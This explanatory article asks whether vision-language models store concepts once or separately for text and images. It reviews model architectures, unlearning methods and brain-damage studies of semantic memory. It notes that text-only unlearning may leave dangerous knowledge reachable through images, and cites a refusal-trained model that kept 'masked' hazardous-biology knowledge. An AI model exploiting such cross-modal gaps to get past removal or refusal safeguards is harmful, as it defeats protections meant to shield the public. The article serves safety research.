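# Are dangerous concepts stored once or per modality in multimodal models?

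## What it means for a concept to be stored once or per modality

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images as well as text and answers in text. A user can therefore ask it about the same subject in two ways. For example, a user can type "Is foxglove poisonous, and which organ does it affect?", or upload a photograph of this common garden flower and ask "Is this poisonous, and which organ does it affect?" The correct answer to both questions is that foxglove is poisonous to eat and mainly affects the heart. The questions differ only in modality, which is the kind of input used to present the subject.

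Suppose a developer trains the model on typed questions about foxglove until it no longer answers them correctly. Researchers call this machine unlearning. Whether the model still answers correctly about the photograph depends on how it stores the information. If both inputs lead to one internal representation of foxglove, damaging that representation should affect answers to both. If words and pictures have separate representations, the model may still answer correctly about the photograph. This matters little for a garden flower, but if the subject is how to make a weapon and the removal affects only typed questions, people can still get the information by using images. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Modality to Forget Them All* that most developers use text for unlearning, even on models that accept images.

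### How an image reaches the language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Pictures must also be turned into vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, describes the usual method. A vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. With patches of that size, an image 224 pixels on a side yields 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. The encoder's layers then mix information across patches, so the vector for a patch of purple petal also carries some information about the whole flower spike. A connector passes the resulting vectors to the language model, and the main designs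 differ mostly in their connectors.

In the simplest design, the connector projects each image vector into the space the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, does this with a small two-layer network. The image and word vectors then form one sequence and pass through the same weights. InstructBLIP, another open model, adds a bottleneck in which 32 learned query vectors collect information from the encoder's output. The language model receives 32 vectors for every image, regardless of its content.

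The third design keeps the image out of the text sequence and instead adds cross-attention layers among the language model's own layers. IDEFICS uses this design, following Flamingo (2022). In a cross-attention layer, each word position computes a query, compares it with keys computed from the image, and takes in a weighted mix of the matching image values. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, places these layers between the language model's self-attention and feed-forward steps, so image information enters repeatedly at different depths. Balaji and colleagues chose LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS for their experiments because all three build on language models from the LLaMA family, which leaves the connector as the main difference.

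Where a concept is stored also depends on which parts a developer trains after joining them. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) reports that cross-attention scored higher than projected tokens when the pretrained encoder and language model stayed frozen. Training those parts as well raised the projected-token score by 12.9 points and the cross-attention score by 0.6, which put projected tokens ahead. A frozen language model keeps every fact where text training put it, so anything the VLM learns from pictures alone must be stored in the connector, the added layers or the encoder.

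Some developers skip the joining step and train on text and images together from the start. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models to compare the approaches and found no inherent advantage in attaching a separate encoder. One of their results suggests that joint training doesn't guarantee a single store. When they divided layers into sub-networks and had each token use only some of them, the models learned weights specific to one modality, which improved their performance.

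Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, varied when images enter training in models of up to 3.5 billion parameters. They estimated that a token of plain text contributes only 0.013 times as much to predicting image captions as a token of caption data. For predicting web documents that mix prose and pictures, a token of plain text was worth at least as much as a token of the mixed data (1.34 times). These figures measure the speed of learning and don't directly show where a model stores what it learned, but they make it risky to assume that whatever a model learned from text carries over to images.

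The terminology is inconsistent. Liew and colleagues use "early fusion" to mean training on both modalities from the first step, while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses it for LLaVA's projected tokens and calls joint training "native fusion".

### Recognising, knowing and refusing

The word "concept" covers at least three things here. The first is recognition, such as identifying the plant in a photograph as foxglove. The second is knowledge of facts or procedures, such as knowing that foxglove affects the heart. The third is refusal, when the model declines to discuss the subject. A model could share one of these between modalities and keep another separate.

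Recognition can fail on its own. *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* found no dedicated plant-identification app that identified foxglove consistently, though these apps are not VLMs. VLMs show much the same pattern with other subjects. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave four current VLMs 1,257 questions about something that only the picture identified. A judge model attributed 76.3% of the wrong answers to misidentifying what was pictured. When the researchers replaced the picture with the name, the models answered 84.9% of those failed questions correctly, so they had the facts but had failed to retrieve them when given the picture.

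A model may also recognize a picture on some attempts and not others. Min and colleagues took questions that a model got right in only some of eight attempts and added a telling visual detail to its reasoning, such as the keys that identify a painted figure as Saint Peter. This raised accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 for a general description of the image. So a model that fails to name a picture once may still have the knowledge it needs to name it. Likewise, a drop in image accuracy after unlearning may not mean that the knowledge is gone.

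In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,090 cultural concepts, such as regional dishes and musical instruments, by name and by image. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave an acceptable definition for 82.8% of the names but scored only 43.1% at recognising the concepts in images. Between the 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a Chinese open model, the definition score rose from 56.2% to 77.4%, but the recognition score rose only from 34.6% to 36.3%. Whether a model could define a concept only weakly predicted whether it could recognise it. Nikandrou and colleagues attribute this to failed access, meaning that the model has stored the facts but cannot retrieve them when given an image.

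*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) found that models answered questions about a subject less accurately from its picture than from its name, even counting only cases in which the model had correctly named the pictured subject. The proposed explanation is that information from the image arrives so late in the model's layers that too few remain to look up the facts. This is a guess about how the model reaches its facts, and it is consistent with the facts being stored only once. As *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) notes, a wrong answer to a picture question can also come from a real gap in knowledge or from faulty reasoning, so the score alone does not identify the cause. All of these tests used harmless subjects, and dangerous procedural knowledge could behave differently.

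Refusal is even further removed from how a concept is stored, because a model can refuse to discuss foxglove and still hold every fact about it. *HARC* (2026) found that in text-only language models, the internal signals for "this request is harmful" and "decline" separate in some layers. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that across ten vision-language models, the decision to refuse depended mainly on the typed request and much less on the image.

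### Three hypotheses

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a model might organise its internal space. It could process each type of data in a separate region, or it could map all types into one common space, so that a photograph and its caption land near each other. Wu, Yu and colleagues favour the second option, which they name after the hub-and-spoke theory of human memory. A third possibility also matters for the question of removal.

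Under a **shared store**, the model has one representation of foxglove, and typed and pictured questions reach it early and use the same components from there on. Under **separate stores**, the model has one representation for words and another for pictures, and it stores the fact about the heart twice. Under a **shared store with separate routes**, the model stores the fact once, but typed questions and photographs reach it through different components. In one plausible version, the model first works out that the picture shows foxglove, perhaps writing the word in its reasoning, and then uses the name to look up the fact as it would for a typed question.

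The hypotheses come apart when something damages the model through one modality only:

| Hypothesis | Damage done through typed questions | Damage done through photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store | Typed and pictured answers fall together | Typed and pictured answers fall together |
| Separate stores | Typed answers fall; pictured answers hold, apart from spillover | Pictured answers fall; typed answers hold, apart from spillover |
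| Shared store with separate routes | Both fall if the damage reaches the store; only typed answers fall if it stays in the text route | Both fall if the damage reaches the store; only pictured answers fall if it stays in the image route |

The first and last hypotheses differ in degree. Every VLM with a vision encoder has some components that only images use, and breaking the encoder would impair answers to questions about images under any hypothesis. The open questions are how far into the language model the image and text routes stay separate, and whether a given unlearning method changes weights before or after they meet.

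### The transfer ratio

One number can summarise such an experiment. Measure accuracy in both modalities before and after unlearning, and express each loss as a share of the starting value. Then:

transfer ratio = (proportional loss in the modality not used for unlearning) ÷ (proportional loss in the modality used)

In an invented example, unlearning with text cuts accuracy from 80% to 40% on typed questions and from 80% to 60% on picture questions. The typed loss is 40/80 = 0.5 and the picture loss is 20/80 = 0.25, so the ratio of picture loss to typed loss is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 means both modalities lost the same share of their accuracy, and 0 means the modality not used for unlearning lost none. The ratio can exceed 1 if picture answers were more fragile to begin with.

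Proportions matter because the two modalities seldom start with equal scores. Gemma 3 27B scored 52.2% on Nikandrou and colleagues' factual questions when the concept was named and 33.7% when it was shown in an image. If unlearning halved both scores, the text score would drop by 26.1 points and the image score by about 16.9. Dividing the image drop by the text drop would give 0.65, which looks like partial transfer even though both scores fell by half. Multiple-choice tests also need a correction for guessing. With four options, guessing scores 25%, so a fall from 80% to 25% is a total loss, but the formula counts it as 0.69. Subtracting the chance level from every score first corrects this.

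The ratio also needs a control, because a model badly damaged by training fails at everything in both modalities and shows a ratio near 1 for reasons unrelated to foxglove. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in text-only research by dividing the accuracy lost on unrelated questions by the accuracy lost on the target. A transfer experiment should also report accuracy on unrelated questions in both modalities.

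With these precautions, a ratio near 1 is evidence against separate stores, and a ratio near 0 is evidence against a single store that unlearning has damaged. A ratio in the middle, such as the 0.5 from the example, is much harder to interpret because both arrangements can produce the same scores. With separate stores, unlearning might wipe out half of the typed facts and, because the two stores share some weights, a quarter of the pictured ones, leaving typed accuracy at 40 and pictured accuracy at 60. With one store and separate routes, unlearning might destroy a quarter of the facts themselves, lowering accuracy in both modalities to 60, and also block the text route to a third of the remaining facts, lowering typed accuracy to 40.

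Distinguishing a single store from separate stores takes other evidence. Comparing answers fact by fact helps somewhat. If a single store lost a quarter of its facts, the facts missing from picture answers should also be missing from typed answers. But spillover between separate stores could produce a similar overlap if it affected the same facts in both. A more direct test is to check which components inside the model it uses to answer each kind of question.

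### How unlearning works

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal outcome of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set, the examples that mark what to remove. Training a new model without those examples would achieve this, but few developers will pay for that, so most adjust the existing model instead. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) writes the general objective for multimodal models as a sum of two terms. The first weakens the model's responses on the forget set, and the second preserves its performance on a retain set of other material. Methods differ mainly in the first term. The forget set in that paper consists of images paired with text. If it contained only text, the objective would include nothing about images, and any effect on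 the model's responses to them would be a by-product.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the answers in the forget set less probable instead of more probable. The updates do not shrink once an answer has become improbable. Zhang and colleagues show that the model can drift away from its starting point at a steady rate for as long as training continues, until it writes gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Adding a retain term or stopping early limits the harm. In Ye and colleagues' tests on the text-only model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which targeted facts about 200 public figures, gradient ascent cut accuracy on the targeted facts from 92.3% to 46.8% and accuracy on unrelated questions from 92.1% to 79.3%.

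**Preference-based suppression** weakens the push of gradient ascent as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. Preference training normally uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Negative preference optimization (NPO), introduced by Zhang and colleagues, uses only the worse answer, which comes from the forget set. Let r be the probability that the current model gives the unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), averaged over the forget set, where the developer chooses β. The resulting push equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. As β approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. On a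 benchmark of 200 invented authors, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when the task was to forget half of them. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, it forgot more than gradient ascent on the same Llama model (down to 35.1%), but unrelated accuracy also fell further, to 73.1%.

**Training to refuse** teaches the model a new answer without directly changing the old one. The developer trains the model to answer each question in the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know", and continues ordinary training on the retain set. *Replay What Matters* (2026) lists this procedure among the standard baselines. Ye and colleagues observed that the refusals can spread to unrelated questions. The training can also hide knowledge without removing it. In *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), Gu, Du and colleagues tested a refusal-trained model on hazardous biology and found that it often declined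 open questions but still scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions about the same subject. They call this "masked knowledge".

Other methods train the model on invented false answers or scramble its internal representation of the forget set, and many experiments combine several objectives. Balaji and colleagues use three: gradient ascent on harmful answers, training towards a fixed refusal, and a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless inputs. The refusal term has twice the weight of the ascent term. If harmful answers to pictures become rarer after such training on text, we cannot tell from the number of harmful answers whether the model lost the knowledge or kept it and the refusal carried over from text to pictures.

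## What brain damage shows about where concepts are kept

Long before vision-language models existed, neurologists were asking whether the brain stores a concept once or once per modality. Some people with brain damage cannot name a cup they are looking at but name it at once when they pick it up. Others lose the concept itself, so that the word "cup", a picture of one and the object in their hand all mean little to them. Researchers have tried to answer the question by comparing which failures occur together and which occur alone.

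### The hub-and-spoke theory

More than a century ago, Carl Wernicke and Theodor Meynert proposed that the brain has no single place for concepts. In their account, described in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* (Lambon Ralph, 2014), the brain records the taste of an apple in areas for taste, its appearance in areas for vision and its name in areas for language. These areas are connected, so tasting an apple also brings back its colour, its name and how to peel it. Wernicke and Meynert concluded that only damage across the whole brain could destroy a person's knowledge of concepts, because smaller damage would not stop the records from reactivating one another.

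The hub-and-spoke theory, which Patterson, Nestor and Rogers put forward in 2007, keeps these records as "spokes" and adds a hub that links them. Its supporters place the hub in the anterior temporal lobes, the front part of the brain regions behind the temples. Seeing an elephant activates a visual spoke, which activates the hub, which then activates the spokes for the animal's name, sound and way of moving. Reading the word "elephant" activates the language spoke, which activates the same hub.

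A visual spoke holds knowledge of what things look like. People draw on it to answer "What colour is an elephant?" even when they hear the question and see nothing, so it is not a separate store for pictures. Researchers on both sides have sometimes confused the kind of information with the kind of input, and several of the disputes below depend on this distinction.

Lambon Ralph argues that the brain needs a hub, even if the spokes already connect to one another, because features combine in complicated ways. Coffee pots can be glass, porcelain or copper, so sorting vessels by use gives different groups from sorting them by material. People need both groupings, one for making a drink and the other for washing up without breaking anything. A favourite teapot is also still a teapot after it loses its lid. Lambon Ralph compares features to the ingredients in baking, where croissants and buttered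 crumpets contain the same ingredients but follow different recipes. In the theory, the hub is like the recipe because it represents how features go together, which lets people apply what they know about teapots to one they have never seen.

Later versions of the hub-and-spoke theory, including a 2017 review by Lambon Ralph and colleagues, describe a graded hub. Parts of the anterior temporal lobes with stronger connections to vision contribute more to visual knowledge, and parts with stronger connections to language contribute more to verbal knowledge. The centre serves all modalities about equally. Critics regard this as a retreat from the original claim.

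### Semantic dementia

Most of the evidence for a hub comes from semantic dementia, a degenerative disease in which the anterior temporal lobes shrink on both sides of the brain and people gradually lose their knowledge of concepts. Early on, patients still speak fluently, see normally and remember recent events. They lose detailed knowledge first. *A duck with four legs* (Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2003) gives an example from an earlier study that tested naming four times over 18 months. The name given for a duck changed from "duck" to "swan", then "bird", then "animal".

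These patients have trouble understanding words, pictures, sounds, smells and touch, and also trouble speaking, drawing and using objects. Lambon Ralph concludes that the anterior temporal lobes help to represent all concepts, whatever the modality. If so, Wernicke and Meynert were wrong to think that losing concepts of every kind requires global damage, since much of the brain still works well in these patients.

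*The Selective Impairment of Semantic Memory* (Warrington, 1975) gave the first detailed modern account. The three patients Warrington studied failed to recognise common objects and had lost knowledge of both pictures and words, with details again more vulnerable than broad categories. She also presented evidence that intellectual decline, poor perception and difficulty in speaking could not explain these failures. Silveri (2025, *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*) judges that all three probably had semantic dementia, although doctors at the time described the dementia as of unknown origin.

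Warrington tentatively favoured separate stores. Two of her patients did unequally well with words and pictures. Shelton and Caramazza (1999) report in *Deficits in lexical and semantic processing* that E.M. made 58% of decisions about meaning correctly from words (70 out of 120) and 78% from pictures (93 out of 120). A.B. did better with words, but it is unclear by how much because the paper gives the word score as both 75% and 80 out of 120, which is 67%. A.B.'s picture score was 75 out of 120, or 63%.

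The discrepancy matters because neuropsychologists rely heavily on double dissociations, in which one patient does better at one task and another patient does better at the other. A single patient who does worse with words might just find the word task harder, but it is much harder to explain two patients with opposite patterns that way. If A.B.'s scores differed by only five questions out of 120, the 1975 patients provide one clear dissociation and one that could easily be due to chance.

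### Testing the same concepts in several modalities

A patient who does badly with both pictures and words could have one damaged store or two. To tell which, researchers check whether the patient fails on the same items each time. In *Non-verbal semantic impairment in semantic dementia*, Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2000) gave ten patients with semantic dementia tests of sound recognition and of association between concepts, using words, pictures and sounds. The patients did badly on both verbal and non-verbal tests, and their scores correlated with those on other tests of conceptual knowledge. A patient who failed on an item in one condition also tended to fail on it in the others. Bozeat and colleagues concluded that the disease was degrading a single central network.

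This kind of agreement can distinguish one damaged store from two. Suppose a patient recognises 32 of 64 objects from pictures and 32 from spoken names. If two stores had each lost half their contents at random, the patient would recognise about 16 objects both ways. If there were only one store, the patient would recognise close to 32 both ways.

However, patients do not lose concepts at random. Bozeat and colleagues found that they kept familiar concepts better than unfamiliar ones. Suppose half the objects are familiar, and two separate stores each keep 80% of the familiar objects and 20% of the others. The patient still scores 32 out of 64 in each modality, but now recognises about 22 objects in both, even without a shared store. Agreement between modalities therefore supports a single store only to the extent that it exceeds what familiarity and similar factors would produce.

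The ten patients did better with pictures than with words or sounds. Bozeat and colleagues argue that this does not require separate stores, because a picture contains part of the answer. A person who has forgotten what a fork is can still see its handle and prongs, but the word "fork" and the sound of a telephone contain no such clues to what they refer to. Damage to a single store would therefore lower scores on words more than scores on pictures. This explains E.M.'s results in Warrington's study, but not those of a patient who does worse with pictures, which makes such patients more important to the debate.

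In the 2003 study, six patients drew 64 objects from their spoken names. To keep artistic skill from affecting the scores, Bozeat and colleagues asked eight healthy volunteers to draw the same objects and counted only the features that at least six of them included. The patients drew 53% of these features on average, and the volunteers drew 95%. Patients often left out an object's distinctive features. When drawing living things, they also added features typical of other animals, such as the four legs on the duck in the paper's title. In a follow-up experiment, three patients copied drawings better with the original in front of them than after a delay, so difficulty handling a pencil does not explain the errors.

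Across the six patients, drawing scores correlated almost perfectly with scores for naming pictures and for matching spoken words to pictures (between 0.96 and 0.99). The severity of the disease alone could produce these correlations, because the patients ranged from 29 out of 30 to 8 out of 30 on a general test of mental function. Any abilities that decline as the disease advances will correlate closely across such a range, even if they have nothing else in common. Agreement on individual items within one patient is better evidence because overall severity cannot produce it.

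*Selective impairment of semantics in lexical processing* reports similar results in K.E., a patient without semantic dementia. K.E. named objects aloud, in writing and by touch, read words, wrote to dictation, and matched words to pictures, with very similar rates and kinds of error in all of these tasks. The paper attributes the errors to damage in one system that every task requires. K.E. kept some knowledge of every item when tested with pictures, which again fits the idea that pictures supply part of the answer.

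#### Using objects

Patients can also show knowledge of an object without words by using it, but the results here are less consistent. Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2002), in *When objects lose their meaning*, tested eight patients and found that those who knew more about a set of objects also used them more successfully. But Buxbaum (1997), in *The Role of Semantic Memory in Object Use*, describes D.M., a patient with semantic dementia who used single objects almost normally despite a moderate to severe loss of knowledge about what objects are for. Hodges, Bozeat and colleagues (2000), in *The role of conceptual knowledge in object use*, addressed other reports of spared object use in a study of nine cases.

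One explanation is habit. In *The influence of personal familiarity and context on object use* (2002), two patients used their own belongings more successfully than different-looking objects of the same kind. Testing them at home instead of in the laboratory made no difference. If the patients still had the general concept of a corkscrew, an unfamiliar corkscrew should have caused little trouble. They seem to have kept practised responses to particular objects. A VLM could also answer correctly about a familiar image after losing the general concept, which is a reason to test unlearning with new images.

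#### Failing in every modality without losing the store

Patients can also fail with both words and pictures because they cannot select the knowledge a task requires. Lambon Ralph distinguishes stored knowledge from the control processes that select it. Moving a piano, for example, calls for different knowledge from playing one, and a person has to bring up the right part and suppress the rest. Patients with semantic aphasia, which usually follows a stroke, seem to keep their concepts but cannot use them appropriately. *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* reports that these patients get worse with both words and pictures when a test keeps cycling through the same few items.

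Damage to a shared process that operates on the store can therefore cause bad scores in every modality, even when the store is intact. Item-by-item agreement also helps distinguish this from lost knowledge. A patient who still has the knowledge should manage an item under some conditions and fail on it under others, while a patient who has lost it should fail throughout. A VLM trained to refuse may likewise score badly in every modality while still having the knowledge.

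### Magnetic stimulation in healthy volunteers

Brain damage from disease spreads and cannot be undone, so some researchers have used transcranial magnetic stimulation instead. A coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt activity in the cortex beneath it. Researchers can then use the same test items to compare the effects of disrupting different regions in the same person.

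Lambon Ralph reports that Pobric and colleagues stimulated two brain regions while volunteers named objects. Stimulating the anterior temporal lobe slowed naming equally for animals, objects that people handle and man-made objects that they don't handle, which is consistent with the region acting as a hub. Stimulating a part of the parietal lobe involved in knowing how to manipulate things slowed only the naming of man-made objects that people handle, which is consistent with that region acting as a spoke.

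That experiment compared kinds of object, so it doesn't show whether words and pictures depend on the same tissue. Pobric and colleagues tested this in another experiment by stimulating the temporal pole, the foremost tip of the temporal lobe. Gainotti (2014), in *Why Are the Right and Left Hemisphere Conceptual Representations Different?*, acknowledges that stimulation on either side disrupted the understanding of words and of pictures equally. Gainotti argues against a single store, which makes this acknowledgement somewhat more convincing. Studies that Lambon Ralph reviews found that anterior temporal stimulation had no such effect on equally difficult tasks that don't involve meaning, such as judgements about numbers.

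If disrupting a region with stimulation slows answers, the region contributes to the task, but it may only pass information along rather than store concepts. Lambon Ralph also places the centre of the hub on the underside of the temporal lobe, some way behind the pole, and warns that studies focused on the pole can miss it. If he is right, the stimulation that affected words and pictures equally was aimed at the edge of the hub or at tissue connected to it.

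### Optic aphasia

People with optic aphasia have difficulty naming what they see, but they can name the same things by touch or from a description. They seem to understand what they are looking at, unlike people who fail to recognise objects by sight. A patient shown a cup might mime drinking from it but be unable to name it.

Supporters of separate stores argued that seeing the cup gives the patient access to a visual store, which is enough for miming. Naming requires a verbal store, and the damage has cut the link between the two. This explanation depends on the patient's understanding of pictures being intact, so the debate turned to how well researchers had tested that understanding. Shelton and Caramazza review several cases, including one known as E.M., who is not Warrington's patient of the same initials.

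| Patient | Naming by sight | Naming by touch | Easier tests of understanding by sight | Detailed questions about what they saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E.M. | 21% | 68% | 97% (judging similar function), 100% (miming) | – |
| J.B. | 45% | 75% | 75% (miming) | 62% |
| D.H.Y. | 4% | 94% | Very good | 50–88% |

E.M. is weaker evidence for two stores than it appears, because both of the tests E.M. passed can be passed with partial information. The shape of a saw is enough to suggest a back-and-forth movement, and telling an animal from a plant takes little knowledge of either. J.B. and D.H.Y. also did better on such tests than on naming, but both had trouble when researchers asked for detail. When shown pictures, D.H.Y. could not reliably say which two of a light switch, a light bulb and a traffic light were most closely related, or whether an animal was edible, but performed normally on the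 same questions without pictures.

D.H.Y. had the knowledge and could reach it through other modalities, but could retrieve only some of it from a picture. A single shared store with a damaged visual route is enough to explain this. VLMs showed a similar pattern in Min and colleagues' tests, answering most of the picture questions they had failed once they were given the name. Lambon Ralph describes word deafness as the reverse case, in which patients struggle to understand a word they hear but give full information about the same thing when they read the word or see a picture.

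It is unknown whether E.M. would also have failed harder questions, so the single-store reply is convincing for two of these patients and plausible for the third. A disorder similar to optic aphasia can affect touch. Patient R.G. named 62.5% of objects by touch, compared with 96% by sight and 98.8% by sound, but could correctly handle objects without being able to name them. Handling an object correctly may again require only part of what a person knows about it.

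Shelton and Caramazza also describe A.R., whose reading improved with certain hints. A.R. read a word such as "pyramid" correctly 61% of the time after hearing "Egypt" but 45% of the time after seeing a picture of a pyramid. Warrington and Shallice, who studied A.R., inferred that information could not pass from a visual store to a verbal one. A single store would produce the same result if pictures had only a weak route into it, because a picture would then retrieve too little information to help. *Semantic systems or system?* (1988) reviewed such evidence, along with modality-specific aphasias and disorders of semantic memory, and found only equivocal support for more than one semantic system.

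### Losses that depend on both category and modality

McCarthy and Warrington reported a more difficult case in 1988. Their patient, T.O.B., could no longer say much about living things when he heard their names, but he could still describe the same animals well from pictures. His knowledge of man-made objects was much better preserved in both modalities. He understood the names of objects, so a general problem with words cannot explain his deficit, and he recognised animals in pictures, so a general loss of knowledge about animals cannot explain it either. McCarthy and Warrington concluded that the brain has a separate meaning system for each modality, and that damage can affect one category within one system.

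A single-store account might explain T.O.B.'s impairment as the combination of two disadvantages. Words give no hint of their meaning, as Bozeat and colleagues point out, so mild damage affects them first. Living things also share more features with one another than man-made objects do, which makes them easier to confuse once details are lost. Names of living things have both disadvantages, so they should be affected first. If this account is right, T.O.B. should also have had trouble with pictures of animals when the questions were detailed enough, as J.B. and D.H.Y. did with pictures in general. If he answered such questions normally, separate stores would be the better explanation.

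In *Neural subsystems for object knowledge*, Hart and Gordon describe another patient, K.R., who could not name animals but had no difficulty naming other things. They present this as direct evidence for a division between visual and language-based knowledge. But K.R. failed to name animals whether tested by sight or hearing, as would be expected if a shared stage were damaged. A division between knowing what an elephant looks like and knowing other facts about it also fits the hub-and-spoke theory, whose spokes already separate kinds of information.

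It is also uncertain how often semantic dementia affects one category more than another. In *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* (2019), Snowden, Harris and colleagues found that patients with semantic dementia named an average of 6.9 out of 20 living or natural items and 9.7 out of 20 man-made ones. However, the man-made items were more familiar, and Lambon Ralph maintains that category differences rarely if ever appear once researchers match items for familiarity, typicality and similar factors.

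### Left and right

Gainotti argues most directly against a single store for all modalities. He proposes that the left anterior temporal lobe holds mainly verbal representations and the right holds mainly pictorial ones. In his view, patients with advanced semantic dementia lose both kinds because the disease has by then damaged both lobes, so they only appear to have lost a single store. Earlier in the disease, when one side is often much more damaged than the other, the losses should differ by modality.

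Brain damage can, to some extent, affect recognition from pictures and from words separately. Gainotti cites a study by Snowden and colleagues in which patients with more damage on the left recognised famous people better from their faces than from their names, while patients with more damage on the right showed the opposite pattern. The study also used picture and word versions of the Pyramids and Palm Trees test, in which a patient decides, for example, whether a palm tree or a pine tree goes with a pyramid. Patients who were better with faces than with names also did better on the picture version. This is a double dissociation between groups of patients, and stronger evidence than Warrington's pair. In a second study by the same researchers, faces and names again distinguished the groups, but the difference between the picture and word versions only approached statistical significance.

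Brain scans support the same conclusion. Mion and colleagues found that activity in the left fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the temporal lobe, predicted how well patients with semantic dementia named pictures, while activity on the right predicted how well they matched related pictures. Naming a picture requires recognising it as well as finding the word, so it's an imperfect test of verbal knowledge, as Gainotti concedes. Silveri takes a similar view of the clinical symptoms, in which damage mainly on the left impairs naming and understanding words, while damage mainly on the right impairs face recognition and changes social behaviour.

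Lambon Ralph replies that the left anterior temporal lobe has stronger connections to the areas that produce speech, so damage there would impair naming more than damage on the right, even if both sides held the same knowledge. This explains the naming results well, but it explains less well the results from the picture version of the Pyramids and Palm Trees test, in which the patient only has to choose a picture. Explaining those results requires a graded hub, with its right side more closely connected to vision.

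Gainotti describes something close to that kind of hub. In his view, the two sides of the brain differ only in degree. Language dominates on the left, sensory information dominates somewhat less strongly on the right, and each concept draws on several sources that converge. Researchers still disagree about whether the two sides form one store, with each side favoring one kind of information, or two stores that overlap heavily.

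Pobric and colleagues' stimulation experiment on words and pictures disrupted one temporal pole at a time. On Gainotti's account, disrupting the left pole should have affected words more and disrupting the right pole should have affected pictures more, but they found neither effect. This answers the objection that patients with advanced disease have lost two stores at once. However, it is one experiment, and Gainotti contrasts it with a larger number of lesion and imaging studies that found differences between the sides.

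### Accounts with no hub

Other researchers accept that knowledge of concepts is widely distributed and see no need for a hub. They think concepts arise from the joint activity of brain regions for perception, action and language, much as Wernicke and Meynert proposed. Some add that language itself could group things that look different.

Snowden and colleagues (2019) tested the claim that the anterior temporal lobes are special. They compared 32 patients with semantic dementia and 71 with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, a related disease that mainly changes conduct and judgement but often affects naming too. A neurologist who had not seen the test results rated the shrinkage in different parts of each brain. In semantic dementia, worse naming correlated with more shrinkage of the left temporal pole. Worse word comprehension correlated with more shrinkage of regions further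 back, including the fusiform gyrus, but its correlation with temporal pole shrinkage did not reach significance.

The correlation between comprehension and shrinkage was –0.46 for the left temporal pole, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and –0.49 for the superior temporal gyrus, which was. With about 30 patients, correlations this close cannot show that one region matters and the other doesn't. The fusiform gyrus had a stronger correlation, at –0.62.

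In the same study, Snowden and colleagues also made a more persuasive comparison, using the 15 patients with the behavioural disease who were worst at naming. As a group, these patients named objects and matched words to pictures about as badly as the patients with semantic dementia, yet their left temporal poles had shrunk significantly less. So the amount of damage to the pole does not determine how much knowledge a patient loses.

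Both results are evidence against a hub at the pole. They are weaker evidence against Lambon Ralph's current account, because he had already placed the hub's centre behind the pole, on the underside of the lobe. Snowden and colleagues considered moving the hub to the fusiform gyrus but rejected this, partly because several other regions also correlated with performance and partly because living and man-made items showed different patterns. They suggest that there may be no central representation and that semantic dementia may instead cause a widespread loss of connections. They note that the disease characteristically damages the fibres between neurons more than the cell bodies. In their comprehension test, patients matched words to pictures, so the test always used both modalities and could not show whether each has its own store.

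#### Damage that spreads too far

A hub is difficult to locate from semantic dementia alone. The disease affects both sides of the brain, and Murphy, Rueschemeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe*, note that it increasingly reaches the frontal lobes and the back of the temporal lobes. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *White matter network underlying semantic processing*, add that these patients always have damage to both the suspected hub and its connections. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the patients' test scores whether the store is gone or unreachable.

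Xiao and colleagues therefore turned to 79 stroke patients whose left fusiform gyrus was undamaged. They measured how well connected this and other regions were, and gave each patient six general tests of knowledge using pictures, written words, sounds and definitions. The connectivity of the left fusiform gyrus predicted overall performance, even after they accounted for the total volume of damage, and they conclude that the region is the hub. On the two tests that differed only in modality, the patients averaged 87% with pictures and 88% with written names, against 94% and 96% for healthy volunteers, so the two modalities suffered about equally. However, an average over 79 people can hide opposite patterns in individuals. The study also shows that disconnecting an intact region can impair knowledge, which is what Snowden and colleagues suspect happens in semantic dementia.

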